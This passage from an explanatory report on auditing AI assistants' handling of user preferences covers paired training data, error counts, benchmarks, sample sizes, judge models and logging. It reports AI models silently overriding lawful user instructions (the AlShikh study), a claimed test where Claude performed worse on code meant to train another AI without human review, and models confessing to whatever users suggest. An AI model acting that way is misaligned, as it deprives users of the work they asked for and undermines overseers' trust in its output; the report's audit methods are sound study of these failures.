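Training would pair a situation where a preference applies with one where it doesn't, and reward the assistant only when it handled both correctly. *PairPref* used such pairs for testing. An assistant that applies every preference gets half of the individual situations right but none of the pairs. One that applies 90% of suitable preferences and 30% of unsuitable ones would get about 63% of pairs right (0.9 × 0.7), if its errors were independent.

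If a friend's presence always made a preference unsuitable in the training set, the assistant would learn to drop preferences whenever a friend appeared. Other pairs therefore have to reverse the label, for example with a friend who came to try the spicy noodles. Examples involving recent behaviour need the same variety. After a month of Japanese searches, some users would say they now want answers in Japanese, and others would say they still want English. Where nothing in the history distinguishes the two cases, the assistant should ask or offer both languages.

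The closest example is the benchmark in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. Some of its incorrect replies follow an outdated preference, and others wrongly assume the user has changed their mind, so training on examples like these could penalize both errors.

**Rewarded disclosure.** The reward should reflect what happens to the user after the answer, not just their first reaction. In the earlier example, a wrong override caused an average loss of 5.25 when half of users noticed it, but only 0.5 when all of them noticed and undid it. An assistant rewarded for avoiding these losses would learn to announce its overrides. But the notice itself shouldn't earn points, or the assistant could learn to override people in order to disclose it. A safer design subtracts points for undisclosed overrides and never scores a disclosed wrong override above following the preference.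 Rewarded disclosure is the least tested of the three features. *Remembered as Brief* greatly reduced undisclosed omissions with a one-line instruction, but it did not train models to disclose them.

A set made of pairs would also have its own bias, because the preference is unsuitable in exactly half of the situations. Suppose that only 5% of stated preferences are unsuitable in real use. A model that had learned the 50% rate would overestimate the odds that a preference is unsuitable by a factor of 19. When it estimated a 60% chance, the true chance would be about 7%, so it would override many people who still wanted what they had asked for. The company could correct this as it would the bias that Jang and colleagues found, by adjusting every decision score by one constant. Here it would add log 19, or about 2.9, to the score for "Apply". It would first need to measure how often preferences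 are unsuitable in real use.

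## Auditing overrides

An assistant can respect stated preferences well on average and still fail particular groups of users. Auditors can look for these failures by giving the assistant test cases with known right answers or by sampling real conversations. Companies can do both, but outsiders can usually use only test cases.

### Four errors to count

| Error | What the assistant does | Count it as a share of |
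|---|---|---|
| Wrong override | Acts against a stated preference that the user still holds | Cases where the preference still holds |
| Missed revision | Follows a stated preference that no longer holds or doesn't apply | Cases where it no longer holds or doesn't apply |
| Silent override | Overrides without telling the user | All overrides |
| Needless question | Asks when acting at once had the lower expected loss | Cases where acting at once was better |

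The last column matters because most requests involve no conflict between what the user states and what the context suggests. An assistant can therefore have a low error rate overall but a high one in the cases where the error was possible, as in the example of 10,000 people in Tokyo.

Adding the errors together hides the trade-off between them. In a hypothetical example, three assistants each face 1,000 conflicts, and the stated preference still holds in 900 of them. The last two columns use the losses assumed earlier for the Tokyo user's language setting and for the oven.

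| Assistant | Wrong overrides | Missed revisions | Questions | Right in the end | Total loss, Tokyo | Total loss, oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sometimes overrides | 80 | 20 | 0 | 90% | 880 | 800 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first two assistants have the same accuracy, but the first is better for language settings and the second for ovens. The third is always right but has the highest loss in the Tokyo case. If an auditor publishes the separate counts, readers can apply the losses that fit their use.

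### HumanAgencyBench

A real benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, shows the same problem. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used it to test 25 models on six behaviours that they think help people stay in control of their own lives. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another OpenAI model, o3, scored the answers.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
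| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Following an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a life decision to a user who asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding a user who asked not to be given the answer | 33.5% |
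| Maintain Social Boundaries | Turning down a close relationship that the user proposes | 33.0% |

Two of these behaviours test for wrong overrides. In Avoid Value Manipulation, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model loses points if it steers them towards money. In Encourage Learning, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result "without directly explaining it". Models typically worked through the problem and gave the answer anyway.

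Defer Important Decisions and Maintain Social Boundaries instead give points for not doing what the user asked. An average of all six scores would therefore mix credit for following requests with credit for refusing them. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on Avoid Value Manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard.

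The clarifying test doesn't measure whether models ask needless questions, because every message in it lacks something important, so a model that always asked a well-aimed question would do well. The newest models tested scored 62% to 81%, while 12 older ones scored below 10%.

The scores depend on judgements that people partly disagree about. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, o3 agreed with their average rating moderately well (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others (0.32). The unusual values are also a limitation, because a model that argues with someone about palindromes might accept a more ordinary preference.

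### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test for an unwanted inference is to keep the stated preference fixed, change one signal, and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Social scientists have long used this method to study discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names.

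The auditor then keeps the signals fixed and changes the stated preference. Without this second step, an assistant that answered everyone in English would pass the Tokyo test without reading the language setting.

For the Tokyo account, the baseline could be a user named Emily Clark who has English and metric settings, a Chicago connection and an American phone, and who searches in English.

| Kept fixed | Changed | Passing result |
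|---|---|---|
| English and metric settings | Connection moves to Tokyo | English and kilometres, though prices may change to yen |
| English and metric settings | Phone comes from Japan | No change |
| English and metric settings | A month of searches in Japanese | English and kilometres |
| English and metric settings | Name becomes Haruka Sato | No change except in how the assistant addresses the user |
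| English and metric settings | All four signals change together | English and kilometres |
| All four Japanese signals | Language setting becomes Japanese | Japanese |
| All four Japanese signals | Units setting becomes miles | Miles |
| English setting, all four Japanese signals | User types "use Japanese from now on" | Japanese from then on |

The fifth row is necessary because a system may change the language in response to four weak signals together, even if no single one would be enough. The last row tests for a missed revision.

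If the auditor types every request in English, an English reply shows little, because the assistant may just be matching the language of the message. Better requests are ones the assistant could answer in the wrong language, such as a photo of a menu with no message or a letter in Japanese sent with the word "summary". Each trial should also start from a fresh copy of the account, so that the assistant can't carry over the language of its last answer.

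### Separating an effect from chance

Assistants can answer the same request differently each time, so a single changed answer doesn't prove an override. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), which studies how models choose between two conflicting instructions of equal rank, therefore runs every test three times on each model. It presents the two instructions in both orders, in case a model favours the first or the last. It also rewords the phrase that joins them without changing the meaning, which shows how much answers vary with wording alone.

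For the Tokyo test, the auditor can give each request to both versions of the account and count the pairs in which only one version departs from the setting:

Net effect = (departures only with the Tokyo signals − departures only with the Chicago signals) / number of pairs

Suppose that in 12 of 300 pairs, the assistant breaks the English setting only with the Tokyo signals, and in 3 pairs only with the Chicago signals. The net effect is 9/300, or 3%. If the signals made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but worth repeating.

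### How many trials an audit needs

A clean result doesn't show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

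| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three failures in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 2.6%. To compare two assistants, the auditor needs far more trials, about 2,300 of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking ten questions 30 times each gives 300 answers, but an assistant that handles a question well once will probably do so again. If the correlation between repeats is 0.2, the 300 answers contain about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 7%. Adding new questions is therefore more informative than repeating the same ones.

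Small tests can also exaggerate an effect. In November 2026, some users accused Anthropic's Claude models of secretly sabotaging their work. *Claude正暗中搞砸用户的工作？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 观察者网, describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 received the same programming task with different accounts of what the code was for. When the model was told that the code would help train another AI model and that no human would review it, its success rate was 25% lower than in the control group. In a larger follow-up, the drop in quality was only 7%, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

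### OpenAI's study of names

The largest published test of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), changed only the user's name. The OpenAI study took the opening messages of real conversations and had six of the company's models answer each one several times, with user names typical of women or men. A comparison by race used names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans.

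One request was for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman receives teaching projects and a man receives engineering ones, the pair fits a harmful stereotype. But this would happen in a quarter of pairs even if the model chose between the two meanings at random. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs that went the other way. Under random choice, that rate would also be a quarter, so the net effect would be zero.

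GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers. In early versions, the researchers told it which group had received each answer, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the group labels. They solved this by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o identify which answer would stereotypically go to which group. Its ratings then matched people's closely for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less closely for race (0.34 to 0.75).

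For random messages in English, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest when people asked for a story, at over 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and below 1% for the rest. A small audit could easily miss effects like these. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 trials, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in 300 trials.

An auditor repeating the test needs several wordings of each request, because changing "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects made the difference between names disappear. With GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were also about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions. An audit that used only custom instructions would therefore underestimate the effect on people whose names are in memory.

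The study mostly measures how models guess what users leave unstated, since someone who asks for "ECE" projects hasn't said which meaning they want. To test for overrides, an auditor could add "for my engineering degree" to the request and check whether the model still suggested teaching projects for any name. The study looked for harmful stereotypes and differences in quality, so its low rates don't show that names rarely affect answers in other ways.

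### "I Know Better Than You"

A model can also override an instruction because it disagrees with it, without inferring anything from context. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business tasks in 12 areas, such as writing up payment terms that the user had already negotiated. All the instructions were lawful and clear. Models could suggest changes if they kept them separate from the draft. A silent override meant weakening or altering what the user had asked for without saying so.

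| Model | Silent overrides | Share of all 145 prompts | Share of complete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% | 46.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% | – |

The 13 models outside the Claude family averaged 5.8%. Without Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came closest to Claude, the average was about 4.5%.

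The two percentages for each Claude model differ because some prompts didn't produce a complete case. Judging from the figures, 11 cases were missing for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Fable 5.2, and the lower percentages count all of them as non-overrides. If every missing case were an override, the rates would be 50% and 47%. The gap between the Claude models and the rest therefore holds on these prompts, but the order of the two Claude models is less certain.

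The results for individual areas are much less precise. The two Claude models together silently overrode 70.8% of instructions in legal work, compared with 19.9% for the other models, and about two-thirds in human resources, healthcare operations and finance. But each area had only about 12 prompts, so the legal figure is based on about 24 answers. These areas also had the widest gaps, and the most extreme results from small samples tend to shrink when someone repeats the test.

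AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases. This is weak evidence of why the model changed the text. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) warns that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything", and a model under pressure from a user may confess to whatever the user suggests. A useful control would be to make the same accusation about drafts that followed the instructions. If Claude confessed at a similar rate, the admissions would be worthless as evidence.

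AlShikh, who is chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer according to MIT Technology Review, also has a commercial interest in the result. Writer sells businesses an AI platform built on its own Palmyra models, although its agent product also supports other companies' models, according to AI Engineer's *When Vectors Break Down* (2025). Writer therefore competes with Anthropic for the customers who would care most about these results. This conflict of interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it makes an independent repetition more valuable, preferably by people who don't know which model wrote each draft.

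The paper came out only on 2 December 2026, and no reply from Anthropic or independent replication appears to have been published yet. Days earlier, 观察者网 reported a response to the broader accusations of sabotage from Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic. He said that Claude sometimes makes mistakes but that Anthropic had not trained it to sabotage users' work.

The study measures only one side of the trade-off, so a model that carried out every instruction without comment would get a perfect score, even if the user had made a serious mistake. *Pander Score* (2026) tested the opposite error by giving 18 models tasks that rested on doubtful assumptions. All 18 accepted such assumptions more readily when carrying out an instruction than in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so least, with a score of +12, and Grok-4-1-fast did so most, with +84.

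Because the studies used different Claude models, they can't establish that Claude models question instructions more than others do, and that this helps on one test and hurts on the other. A model could satisfy both tests by writing the payment terms as instructed and adding a note below the draft about a risky clause.

### Judges and published rules

Software can check whether a reply is in English or uses kilometres, but deciding whether a softened contract clause counts as an override takes judgment. When auditors use language models as judges, the choice of model affects the result. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, had five strong models grade the same customer-support conversations as pass or fail. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance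 and 1 is perfect agreement.

When an error is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as in the example of the distress router. If 2% of answers contain a silent override, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of good answers, it will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of all answers. If people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, the auditor can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct the total:

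True rate = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

Auditors can also use judge models to test assistants against their makers' published rules, but those documents are long. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) found that judge models are more lenient when they check an answer against a whole set of rules than when they check one rule at a time. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and said to "try it for a few weeks", without suggesting they see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule about regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

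Every judge tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew. Asking judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training them for the task and writing clearer rules did. An auditor should therefore turn each rule into its own test. To test the rule that a one-off request shouldn't become a lasting preference, the auditor could write "keep it short, I'm on my phone", then open a new conversation on a computer the next day and ask about a tenancy agreement. The judge then only has to decide whether the earlier request shortened the reply.

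### What outsiders can't see

Outside tests can show that an answer changed, but often can't show why. The setting may never have reached the model, or it may have arrived with a memory that contradicted it. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation. Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text, and Claude described further blocks covering memory, past chats and other features. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial parts unpublished.

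The answer may also have come from another model. *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026) reports that safety classifiers can send some Claude Opus 5.5 requests to the older Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Each response includes a field that names the model, but developers can easily miss the switch if their software doesn't record that field. Anyone auditing Opus 5.5 through this route, including AlShikh, needs the field to know which model they tested.

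Some changes don't affect the model's name. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that certain safeguards against AI development work "will not be visible to the user". They would make the model less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings, without switching to another model. Anthropic withdrew this policy after researchers criticized it. Breunig considers the episode a major reason for their distrust of the company. An outside tester would have seen a weaker answer but couldn't have told whether it came from a hidden safeguard or a lack of ability.

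A record kept with each reply would settle most of these questions:

| Question | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Did the stated preference reach the model? | The settings and instructions sent with the request |
| What did the assistant remember? | The memories retrieved, with the user's original words and their dates |
| Which signals could have influenced the answer? | The location, device and history data sent to the model |
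| What produced the answer? | The model's name and any safeguard that changed its behaviour |
| Was there a silent override? | Any preference the system set aside, and the notice it showed the user |

The person who received ChatGPT's daily updates in English despite choosing Korean could have used such a record to check whether the setting had reached the model. Users should be able to see the records for their own conversations. Outside auditors could test a lot without seeing any user's records if companies gave them test accounts in which they could set the location, device, memories and months of invented history. At present, an outsider can change their apparent location with a VPN in seconds but may need weeks to build a realistic history.

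An auditor needs the company's logs to measure how often conflicts occur in real use, because test accounts can't show this. The logs contain private conversations, but the auditor doesn't necessarily have to read them. In the study of names, Eloundou and colleagues removed personal details from the messages, had a model analyse them, and published only totals and general descriptions. They used public conversations for their examples and for the human ratings. Outsiders can copy this method but can't check the results, because the messages remain private. A company could make the results checkable by letting an independent auditor choose the tests, run them on the company's systems, and release only the totals.

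Even complete logs don't record what users wanted, so the company has to ask some of them. It could randomly select a small share of the cases where signals contradict a setting and ask those users whether they still want the setting. Random selection matters because people who complain, or who go back to change a setting, aren't typical. About 400 answers would give the share of outdated settings to within 5 percentage points, if most of the people selected replied. For accounts like the Tokyo user's, the company could then replace the invented 46% with a measured figure.
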